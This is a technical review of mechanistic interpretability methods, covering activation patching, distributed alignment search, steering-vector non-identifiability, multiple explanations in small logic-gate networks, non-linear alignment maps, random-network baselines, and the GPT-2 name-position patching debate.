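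When **w** and **Δ** both vary across pairs, there may be no direction that gives the right effect on every pair. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's counterexamples, the first pair has **w** = (1, 0, 0) and **Δ** = (1, 3, 0), and the second has **w** = **Δ** = (0, 0, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair. Only patching along the third axis has an effect of 1 on the second pair, but it has no effect on the first. The direction with the smallest squared error has a mean effect of about 0.71 across the two pairs.

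IIA is a weaker requirement than any of these because it only checks which side of a threshold the output falls on. An inequality like this can rule out some directions without lowering the dimension of the set. In the two-unit AND network, for example, IIA still allowed a whole interval of angles.

### The angle between change and readout

When all pairs share one readout direction, a single angle determines how far a part can exceed the whole. Let θ be the angle between the readout direction and the mean change in the activation (weighted, if the gradients differ in length, by those lengths). Consider a patch whose direction lies between the two, at an angle φ from the mean change. Its effect, as a multiple of the effect of whole-state patching, is

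cos φ cos(θ − φ) / cos θ.

This equals 1 at φ = 0 and at φ = θ, so patching either the direction of change or the readout direction reproduces the whole-state effect. Every direction strictly between them exceeds it. The product of the two cosines is largest halfway, at φ = θ/2, where the multiple becomes

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

| Angle θ | Largest effect of one direction, relative to the whole state |
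|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 45° | 1.21 |
| 60° | 1.50 |
| 80° | 3.38 |
| 85° | 6.24 |

At 90 degrees the ratio has no finite value, because the whole-state effect is zero while the bisector still has an effect. Large angles are common in practice. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median of 79.7 degrees just before the output on tasks with two possible answers. With a single readout direction, adding dimensions to the subspace leaves the maximum effect unchanged until the patch covers the whole state, at which point the excess disappears.

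If pairs don't share a readout direction, patching part of the state can also be limited to a smaller effect than patching all of it. Take two pairs, one with **w** = **Δ** = (1, 0) and the other with **w** = **Δ** = (0, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on both pairs, but patching along any one direction has a mean effect of exactly ½.

### Where the approximation fails

Additivity fails when the output depends on an interaction between features. Suppose the output is the product h₁h₂, a smooth version of logical AND, with base (0, 0) and source (1, 1). Patching the whole state raises the output from 0 to 1. Patching either coordinate alone leaves the other at 0, so the output stays at 0 and the two separate effects sum to 0. Under the first-order theory, each patch has an effect of ½.

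If we exchange base and source, patching either coordinate alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the separate effects sum to twice the effect of patching both. Averaged over both orders, each coordinate accounts for ½, as the theory predicts. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that second-order errors in the mean always cancel in this way just before the output, provided the test set contains every pair in both orders. They checked the first-order theorems and the error terms in the proof checker Lean.

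The approximation is less reliable inside the network, where the function from activation to output differs between the two orders because the rest of the computation comes from different sentences. Attention also responds non-linearly, since a head that barely attends to a position may start attending to it once a patch is large enough. At 4,894 of 18,221 sites in six small models, at least one trained direction exceeded the theoretical maximum, mostly through attention, so the eigenvalues are not a strict bound inside the network.

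The dimension count generally holds even without the approximation used in the formulas. Requiring a patch to change the output by τ still imposes one equation on the directions, which form a surface of dimension D − 1. If the output varies smoothly with direction, and some directions change it by more than τ and others by less, the solutions in general still have dimension D − 2.

### Steering vectors that act alike

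A related problem arises in steering, where a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activation on every prompt, for instance to make the model's text more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the model's behaviour cannot determine which vector is the right one. They treat the full list of token scores as the output. The Jacobian J of this list with respect to the activation has one row per token, which is the gradient of that token's score. Adding α**v**, where α sets the strength, changes the scores by approximately αJ**v**. If **n** is in the null space of J, then J**n** = 0, so **v** and **v** + **n** have approximately the same effect. If J has rank r, the null space has D − r dimensions, and so does the set of vectors equivalent to **v**.

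This argument applies only if the null space contains a nonzero vector. Each prompt has its own Jacobian, so **n** must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. If it does, testing more prompts will not reveal it.

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector was the mean difference in activation over 50 contrasting pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector of length one at right angles to it and scored the generated texts with pretrained classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as equivalence. With ten random vectors per trait, the average over traits was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. A second test with 50 vectors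 per trait gave ten averages between 0.08 and 0.29, three of them above the threshold. A third test, with changed topics and genres, gave values of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness even on the original kind of prompt. The researchers attribute these high values to noisy classifiers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the mean-difference vector with one from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d for the difference between their effects stayed below 0.27 in all ten cases. They conclude that very different vectors can be equivalent. But PCA does not fix the sign of its direction, and reversing a steering vector reverses its first-order effect. If both vectors had shifted the traits strongly, an arbitrary sign should have produced a large difference in at least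 one case. A simpler explanation is that neither vector moved the classifier scores very much, although they report that steering worked in the intended direction.

The token scores are evidence against a null space, because adding a vector from the null space would leave them almost unchanged. In Qwen, steering for truthfulness moved the list of scores by a distance of 113, and adding a vector of equal length at right angles to the steering vector moved it by a further 118. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, the second distance was between 54% and 105% of the first.

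Venkatesh and Kurapath instead compare adding the vector with replacing **v** with a random vector of the same length. Adding moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing, which they present as evidence of equivalence. However, replacing changes the activation more. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to **v**, so replacing **v** moves the activation by about √2 times the length of **v**, while adding moves it by only the length of **v**. If the scores were equally sensitive to all directions, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73. The ratios for Llama are lower because **v** itself has a larger effect there than the added vector does, and replacing **v** removes that effect.

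### Whether the Jacobian has a null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space takes up 94% of the activation space in Llama and 86 to 88% in Qwen. They base these figures on the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, and acknowledge that they did not verify the link to the Jacobian. The Jacobian shows which directions affect the output, while the covariance only shows which directions the activations vary along. A direction with no variation may therefore be dormant rather than disconnected. The sample size also limits the estimate, because 200 prompts with one activation each cannot give a rank above 199 in any model.

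When the output is the full list of scores, the residual stream has little room for an exact null space. The last step multiplies the normalised final state by the unembedding matrix, which has tens of thousands of rows and only as many columns as the state has entries. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), the scores of a toy model with 64-dimensional states have a rank of exactly 64. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) also finds full rank in the models it surveys, except GPT-2 small.

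Normalisation removes the effect of one or two directions. Rescaling the final state has practically no effect because normalisation divides by the state's size, but the direction of this change differs for every prompt. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. Every layer of GPT-2 takes its input from the residual stream through LayerNorm, so adding the same number to all 768 entries never affects the output, and that direction is exactly disconnected at every layer. Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

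Other directions have only a small effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that about 12 of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small have almost no direct effect on the scores through the unembedding matrix. Some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely to these directions but still influence the output by increasing the size of the final state. The normalisation then scales down everything else, which makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top answer. Holding the normalisation constant removed much of this effect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports similar effects on confidence for some of the directions that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for decomposing activations, finds in this near-null space.

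Sensitivity to directions in earlier layers declines steeply but gradually. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for three language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the map from the first layer to the last has an effective rank of about 7 out of 4,096. This measure weights each direction by its squared amplification, so a few strongly amplified directions dominate it. The individual layers' Jacobians are invertible, because the ratios between their largest and smallest amplification are finite, ranging from about a hundred to a million. Their product is therefore also invertible, so the remaining directions have relatively weak but nonzero effects.

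The weak directions may also differ between prompts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer at the next token for each of four models. The amplifications fell off roughly as power laws, and the average Jacobian could differ greatly from the individual ones. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, set aside 768 of the 2,304 directions in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B as "quiet" because the average Jacobian amplifies them least. They caution that these directions may not form an exact null space and may matter in some contexts.

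Non-identifiability in the residual stream therefore depends mostly on what one measures and how precisely. If the output is one logit difference, the Jacobian has a single row, and on any one prompt D − 1 dimensions have no first-order effect. If the output is the full list of logits, almost every dimension has one, although many of these effects are too small for a text classifier to detect. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the output matrix of each MLP maps 3,072 hidden entries to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changes to the hidden layer within that null space have no effect on any prompt, however one measures the output.

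### Adding a vector and patching a projection

The result for steering does not carry over directly to patching, even where a null space exists. Steering uses its vector once and changes a single output by α**w**·**v**, so the vectors that reach a given target form a flat, unbounded set. Because a patch uses its direction twice, the directions that reach the target form a closed, curved surface.

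This changes what a null-space component does. Suppose that **n** lies in the null space and is at right angles to **d**. Adding **n** to a steering vector leaves the effect as it was. Tilting a patch from **d** towards **d** + **n**, and rescaling to length one, changes the effect to

(**w**·**d**)(**d**·**Δ** + **n**·**Δ**) / (1 + |**n**|²).

The null-space component does not affect the output by itself, but it changes how much of the difference between the runs the patch transfers. In the dormant-direction example, **w** = (0, 1) and **Δ** = (1, 0). Steering with either (0, 1) or (1, 1) raises the output by 1, so adding the null-space component (1, 0) makes no difference to steering. However, patching along (0, 1) has no effect, while patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by ½.

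The counterpart for patching is to enlarge the subspace instead of tilting it. If we scale **n** to length one and add it as a column of P, the patch also copies the source's value along **n**, but to first order the effect doesn't change. A subspace that works can therefore contain any number of null-space directions that contribute nothing, and we can't use the output after a patch to rule them out.

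## Small and untrained networks, and maps that fit any algorithm

In a network with only a few neurons, a researcher can list and test every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for MLPs that compute logic gates. Its main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

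### Counting every explanation

Interpretability researchers usually work in one of two ways. Some look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what its neurons compute. Others start from a high-level algorithm and search for where the network implements it, as DAS does. Méloux and colleagues tested both approaches.

For the circuit-first approach, they ran every subgraph of the network on the XOR inputs, with everything outside the subgraph deleted. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each neuron in the circuits that made no errors. A gate was admissible if a threshold on the neuron's activation separated the inputs that make the gate true from those that make it false. For the algorithm-first approach, they chose two formulas for XOR, tried every assignment of the formulas' intermediate gates to groups of neurons, and computed the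 IIA of each assignment.

| What might have been unique | Result in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit that reproduces the behaviour | 85 circuits without errors |
| The interpretation of a given circuit | 535.8 on average, 45,543 in total |
| The algorithm with an IIA of 1 | Both of the formulas they tried |
| The location of a given algorithm | 159 assignments with an IIA of 1 across the two formulas |

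The 159 assignments use only groups of whole neurons as locations, so they do not come from the continuous families of directions expected from linear algebra. Allowing arbitrary subspaces as locations could add assignments but not remove any.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments in the algorithm-first search rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. Training to a much lower loss reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. In a larger network that tells handwritten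 zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### One mechanism or many

The number of explanations depends on when two explanations count as different, and some of them may describe the same mechanism in too much detail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that a coarser causal model could combine redundant pathways into a single variable. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input into two nodes and outputs "true" if either node is true. Either node is enough on its own, so there are two minimal circuits and no basis for preferring one. A coarser model can cover both circuits by treating the two copies of the input as one variable.

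Méloux and colleagues give detailed results for a second XOR network of the same size, which can be used to test this reply. The network has 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 interpretations in total. One circuit, with two neurons in each hidden layer, has 24 interpretations. In half of these, the first neuron computes NAND (true unless both inputs are 1) and the second computes NOR (true only if both are 0). In the other half, the gates are swapped. Both readings are possible because each neuron's activation falls in steps as more inputs are 1. A threshold between the activations for zero and one such inputs gives NOR, and a threshold between those for one and two gives NAND.

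Many of the other differences involve combinations of values that never occur. No input makes NAND false and NOR true, so for a later neuron that reads both, the labels "OR" and "copy of NAND" agree on every input. Merging interpretations that give every neuron the same value on every input reduces the 24 to six. A patch could separate the merged interpretations by taking one neuron's activation from the input (1, 1) and the other's from (0, 0), which creates the missing combination. The circuit-first search uses no such patches, which helps explain why its counts are so high.

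The algorithm-first search does involve patches, and it is much more selective. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four reached an IIA of 1, in 12 assignments:

| Formula | Neurons that hold its gates | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) | AND in the second neuron of the first layer, OR in the first or third | 2 |
| ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) | The same | 2 |
| ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) ∧ (A ∨ B) | The same, with OR in both neurons, and XOR in one of two second-layer neurons | 4 |
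| ¬(((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) | The same as the previous formula | 4 |

(A gate and its negation count as the same here, since they differ only in which value we call "true".)

The two short formulas turn into each other if we swap true and false in their intermediate gates, and so do the two long ones. The long formulas compute XOR in the second layer and then combine it with OR, which does not change the answer. The reply therefore succeeds so far, because the 12 assignments amount to one account with some redundancy, in which the second neuron holds AND and the first and third both hold OR.

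But the assignments also imply that this account is incomplete. Suppose the base is (0, 0), the source is (0, 1), and we patch the third neuron. OR becomes true and AND stays false, so the output must be "true". If instead the base is (0, 1), the source is (0, 0), and we patch the first neuron, OR becomes false, so the output must be "false". In both patched runs, the first neuron has its activation for (0, 0) and the third has its activation for (0, 1). Only the second neuron differs between them. Its activation must therefore distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1), and the output must depend on that difference, although AND is false for both inputs.

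A simple network would behave exactly this way. Its first and third neurons hold OR, its second holds the number of inputs that are 1, and it computes XOR by outputting "true" if first + third − second is greater than ½. Patching either the first or the third neuron gives an IIA of 1 for OR. Patching the second gives an IIA of 1 for AND, even though that neuron holds a count and no neuron holds AND. Coarser descriptions can remove differences of notation and redundancy, but they do not guarantee that the variable they describe is the one the neurons encode.

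### A theorem about flexible alignment maps

DAS rotates the activation before it swaps coordinates, which limits it to linear subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function to replace the rotation as the alignment map, and its inverse then turns the swapped coordinates back into an activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this function is unrestricted, then for any algorithm that solves the network's task, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention give the output that the algorithm predicts.

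The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for finite texts and for digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some activation from which the rest of the network scores that answer strictly above all others. No input has to produce this activation.
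- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that respects the dependencies between variables, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost surely satisfies the second. The third can fail in principle, because a model with a large vocabulary and a small final state may be unable to rank some tokens first. Earlier work found that this rarely happens in practice.

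In the two-unit AND network, for example, the hidden layer produces a different activation for each of the four inputs (p, q). Consider an algorithm with a variable E that is true if p = q, and an output that is true if E is true and p = 1. This algorithm computes AND correctly, though in a roundabout way. To match it to the network, we can number the activations for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and have the alignment map send activation i to the pair (i, i). The first coordinate stands for E and the second is spare, but each coordinate alone identifies the whole input.

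Let the base be (1, 0) and the source (0, 0). Patching the first coordinate turns (2, 2) into (1, 2). No ordinary input produces this pair, so we can still choose where the inverse map sends it. The algorithm takes E = true from the source and p = 1 from the base, and predicts "true". We therefore send (1, 2) to any unused activation with a positive score, such as (5, 5). There are twelve such mixed pairs, and if we choose a different activation with the right answer for each, the IIA is 100%.

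The general proof does the same, layer by layer. The inputs are countable, so there are only countably many mixed pairs. By the third assumption, at least one activation produces each answer, and because the network is continuous, it gives the same answer throughout a small region around that activation. That region contains uncountably many points, so an unused one is always available.

In this construction, the map contains the algorithm. The network only has to give different answers at different points, and the map works like a lookup table that selects the right point for every pair of inputs. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that training could find it or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others.

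### Why a network that fails the task can still score 100%

The fifth assumption matters on ordinary runs, where nothing is patched. The definition of abstraction covers these runs as well as patched ones. On an ordinary run, applying the alignment map and then its inverse returns the original activation, so no alignment map can correct a wrong answer from the network. The theorem therefore does not cover a network that cannot do the task, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of that network in the full sense.

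IIA does not include this requirement, because it scores only patched runs. When base and source differ, the map determines the activation that the later layers receive, and that activation can lead to the right answer even if the network would have been wrong on both inputs. The other four assumptions are enough for this. A high IIA in an untrained network is therefore not an instance of the theorem, but it relies on the same freedom to set the activation. An easy check is to report the network's accuracy without patches next to its IIA.

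### Experiments with non-linear maps

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training can find such maps. They compared a map that selects individual neurons, a linear map as in DAS, and a RevNet, a neural network whose layers can be inverted exactly. They measured IIA on pairs not used in training.

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and an accuracy above 99%. With linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With RevNets, it was close to 100% in all three layers, which removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network represents these variables. In an untrained network, the most complex RevNet still reached an IIA above 80%.

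No kind of map worked well for the model that stores the identity of the first object. Accuracy stayed near 50%, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the RevNet's limited capacity. When trained on 1,280,000 pairs, the RevNet did not exceed 55% even on those pairs, but when trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on them. The hidden activations seemed to retain the needed information, since they found no two inputs with the same activation among 1,280,000. However, inputs with the same equality values had activations very close together, which makes them hard to separate.

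For language models, they tested four sizes of Pythia, a family with public checkpoints from throughout training, on IOI. The variable was name position, and they patched half the dimensions of the middle layer. Only the first tokens of the two names counted as possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet with a RevNet, the untrained models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored lower than their untrained versions, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions late in training.

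During training, the map needed for a high IIA became simpler. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, while one- and two-layer RevNets reached 100% only later. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

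This suggests that training changed how the model represents the information, even though the highest attainable IIA stayed the same. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read it as support for linear representation, but admit they cannot justify the inference formally. They also note that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

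### What linear maps can distinguish

The most informative experiment uses networks whose algorithm is known. The task is to decide whether ((x₁ = x₂) ∧ (x₃ = x₄)) ∨ ((x₃ = x₄) ∧ (x₅ = x₆)). One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes the two bracketed conjunctions and joins them with OR. The other, And-Or, uses the distributive law. It computes whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the other two equalities holds, then joins these results with AND. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate variables of And-Or-And in its second layer, and another to hold those of And-Or. They then froze the networks and searched for both algorithms in each.

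| The network learned to use | Alignment map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | About 1.00 | About 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | Almost no difference between the two | Almost no difference between the two |
| And-Or | Linear | About 0.65 | About 1.00 |
| And-Or | RevNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Linear maps picked out the right algorithm both times, but RevNets did not. A linear map on these 24-neuron layers has 276 adjustable angles, far too few to store an answer for each of more than a million training pairs, so the network must do most of the computation. These results are good evidence that allowing only linear maps can make IIA informative. But the training method placed the variables in particular neurons, which is the most favourable case for a linear map. A network that learned the same algorithm by itself might store its variables differently.

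The restriction to linear maps is therefore an assumption about how networks encode information, and DAS will miss any variable for which it is false. In the hierarchical equality network, the low linear IIA in the third layer could mean that the equality variables are no longer there, or that the network now encodes them non-linearly. The RevNet's high IIA does not show which is true, because the RevNet might be decoding the variables or computing them itself. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss what the network does, while more flexible maps may find computations that the network does not perform.

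The same problem arises in a network trained in the ordinary way on the distributive-law task. The linear IIA for And-Or-And in its last two layers rose early in training and then fell, while the RevNet IIA stayed close to 100%. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network first used a simple encoding and later a non-linear one.

A similar debate arose over probes, which are classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. A probe can be powerful enough to learn the variable for itself or too weak to detect it. Researchers proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the debate. They recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding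 and an explicit trade-off between accuracy and complexity elsewhere. But even a linear map does not make the answer unique, because many subspaces can have the same effect.

### Testing on new inputs

Since the theorem's map is a lookup table, an obvious safeguard is to test it on inputs it has not seen, though how much this helps depends on which parts of the inputs are new. The IOI test sentences were new, but their names had appeared in training, and accuracy on the untrained models still reached 100%. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, accuracy stayed at 100% with the RevNet and fairly high with the linear map.

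The paper's main text describes this more broadly, as a failure of the learned map to generalise. The detailed results are more favourable to the method, because tests on new names distinguished the trained model from the untrained one even with a flexible map. But these results come from one model size and do not show that the trained model uses the variable as the high-level model specifies.

A map can also generalise to new inputs when the network is untrained. In the hierarchical equality task, the objects are random vectors, so almost every test pair contains objects that were not in the map's training data. The RevNet still scored over 80% on the untrained network, and it cannot have done so by memorising those objects. It probably learned to compare objects itself, since the activation still contains them and a RevNet can compute such a comparison. Testing on new inputs can therefore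 expose memorisation, but a map that computes the variable by a general rule will pass.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network can also serve as a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

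A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05. If every random network reaches an IIA of 100%, as the untrained Pythia models did with RevNets, then p = 1 and the trained model's perfect score is no evidence that training created the variable. The comparison is fair only if the search for a map is equally thorough for every network, so it takes more compute for alignment maps than for simple probes.

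The paper's own experiments with probes show how much the baseline can matter. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat chance at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual tokens and survives a pass through random layers. Comparison with the baseline therefore measures what training adds, not what an activation contains.

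The choice of what to randomise therefore matters too. In an experiment on the locations of places, the researchers kept Pythia's trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the token vectors alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and this comparison isolates their contribution because both networks used the same token vectors. A comparison with a fully random network would have combined the contributions of the trained layers and the trained token vectors.

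Passing the test rules out the possibility that the method would have scored as high on a random network of the same kind, but it does not show which part of training raised the score. Training also changes the layers after the patch, which may become easier to steer towards the right names whether or not the patched subspace holds the intended variable.

Not every explanation found in a random network is false. Méloux and colleagues also examined random networks that happened to compute a logic gate, and again found several explanations for each. These networks do compute the gate, so some account of how they do it must be true, and training cannot be the reason there are several explanations. An untrained baseline also cannot distinguish between rival explanations of a trained network. The 159 assignments in the first XOR network all have an IIA of 1, so they would all receive the same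 p-value if compared with the same set of random scores.

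## GPT-2 experiments on name position and factual recall

The dispute over whether some successful patches are illusions began with experiments on two GPT-2 models. In late 2023, Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 small that change which name completes a sentence, and directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that change a recalled fact, such as the city a landmark is in. Wu and colleagues replied in January 2024, objecting to these experiments and reporting their own results on the name task. Both models are tiny by current standards, but Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 small does the name task, so both groups could compare a trained direction with a known mechanism as well as with the output.

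### The attention heads and the trained directions

The mechanism involves two groups of attention heads. Four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal to the residual stream at the last token, the "to" just before the missing name. This signal depends mainly on whether the repeated name came first or second. The Name Mover heads in layers 9, 10 and 11 read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

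Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction at each of two locations between these groups, both at the last token. One location is the residual stream after layer 8, which the whole signal must pass through. The other is the hidden layer of the MLP in layer 8. The signal can bypass this MLP through the residual stream, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. If a direction there seemed to represent name position, a researcher might place the variable in a layer that plays no real part in the task.

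They also computed a direction without patching. For three Name Movers in layers 9 and 10, they took the difference between the attention scores for the two names and calculated its gradient with respect to the residual stream after layer 8. The average of this gradient over heads and sentences is the direction in which a small change most shifts the Name Movers' attention. Because this direction is derived from the heads that read the signal, it can be used to check the direction DAS finds from the output alone.

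The sentences combine three templates with 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places. The training set uses two templates and half of the words, and the test set uses the rest, so a direction that worked only for particular names or wordings would fail. On the test sentences, GPT-2 small gives the correct name 91% of the time and ranks it above the repeated name about 99% of the time. The base and source in each test pair contain the same two names in opposite orders, so the tests show how well a direction generalises to new sentences but are a weaker check on which variable it carries.

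### Measuring a shift in the odds

The main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference without the patch).

An FLDD of 0% means that the patch had no effect, and 100% means that it left the two names equally likely. Above 100%, the model favours the repeated name, which should happen if the patch transfers name position. A negative value means that the patch strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer.

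| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Name Mover gradient | 111.5% | 45.1% |

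The last column is the share of patches that switch the answer to the repeated name, which is the IIA for name position on these pairs.

Wu and colleagues object that a ratio of log odds can look large when no answer changes. Suppose the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025. The FLDD is about 50%, but the two names were almost equally likely before the patch, and the correct one is still more likely after it. The arithmetic is right, but the example is not typical of the experiment, where the average logit difference without a patch is 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the correct name. An FLDD of 46.7% reduces those odds to about 6 to 1.

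The objection is stronger against the averaging. Makelov and colleagues compute the ratio for each sentence and then average, so a few sentences with an ordinary logit difference near zero could distort the result. They also interpret a mean above 100% as a sign that the patch reverses the model's preference more often than not. Patching along the Name Mover gradient is a counterexample, since it has an FLDD of 111.5% but changes only 45.1% of answers. Mean logit differences before and after the patch would be easier to interpret.

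### The direction in the MLP layer

Patching along the trained MLP direction roughly halves the log odds of the correct name. Patching all 3,072 hidden values, which also replaces the component along that direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. This contrast is the main evidence that the layer does not normally pass on name position.

The null-space test supports the same conclusion. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero reduces the FLDD from 46.7% to 13.5%. The original code rescales the remaining part to length one, so a shorter vector does not explain the drop.

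The row-space part of the direction has length 0.75 and the null-space part 0.65. If the effects are roughly linear, the row-space part at its original length accounts for 0.75² × 13.5%, or about 8 of the 47 percentage points. The other 39 come from differences between the two runs along the null-space part, which the patch turns into movement along the row-space part. The null-space part alone necessarily has an FLDD of exactly 0%.

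Makelov and colleagues also plotted the activations along each part. Sentences with the two name orders separate much more clearly along the null-space part than along the row-space part, so they describe the row-space part as relatively dormant. Wu and colleagues reply that this separation is not causal evidence. They cite earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which neurons closely tracked a concept but had little or no effect on tasks that used it.

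That is true, but here it supports the original argument that the null-space part tracks name position without affecting the output. The plots only need to show that it tracks position, because the evidence about effects comes from the output matrix and the patches.

Makelov and colleagues also measured the patch's downstream effect by projecting the MLP's output onto the Name Mover gradient. In ordinary runs, the projection depends only weakly on the order of the names, but after the patch the dependence is strong and has the opposite sign. The patch therefore makes the layer send the Name Movers a signal that it hardly sends otherwise.

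Wu and colleagues instead interpret the low IIA of 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They compare it with GPT-2 small's 91.6% accuracy on the task and with their own study of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model, where DAS reached an IIA of around 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input. A researcher who judged directions by IIA would have rejected this one and avoided the mistake.

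Both groups therefore doubt that this MLP carries name position in ordinary runs. They disagree about whether a reasonable researcher could have concluded that it does. Makelov and colleagues argue that one could, because four heads write the signal and three heads do most of the reading. If three components each shifted the log odds by half, together they would change the answer. On this view, a 46.7% shift from one direction in one layer would look like an important part of the mechanism.

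### How the signal spreads across heads

In their reply, Wu and colleagues trained single DAS directions on 200 pairs and tested them on the held-out template. They reproduced the main contrast, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% in the MLP's hidden layer. Within layer 8, the IIA was 11% at the layer's input, 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% at the layer's output, so attention adds most of the signal. At earlier tokens the IIA was close to zero, and one direction spanning the 16 tokens before the last reached only 3%.

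The IIA was also about 0% at the input and output of every MLP, which suggests that the MLPs make little use of information about name position. Wu and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers carry little or no such information, but this goes too far because an MLP can receive information without using it. Each MLP receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, and in layer 8 this copy already includes what the S-Inhibition heads wrote. Patching the copy affects only what the MLP does with it, while the original signal continues along the residual stream.

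They then examined the individual heads in layer 8. A direction trained on any one head had an IIA of 0%. When they trained on all the heads except one, leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the IIA most. Wang and colleagues had identified these same two heads. But training on heads 6 and 10 together gave an IIA of less than 20%, and the IIA kept rising as they added more heads. They conclude that name position is distributed across the layer's heads.

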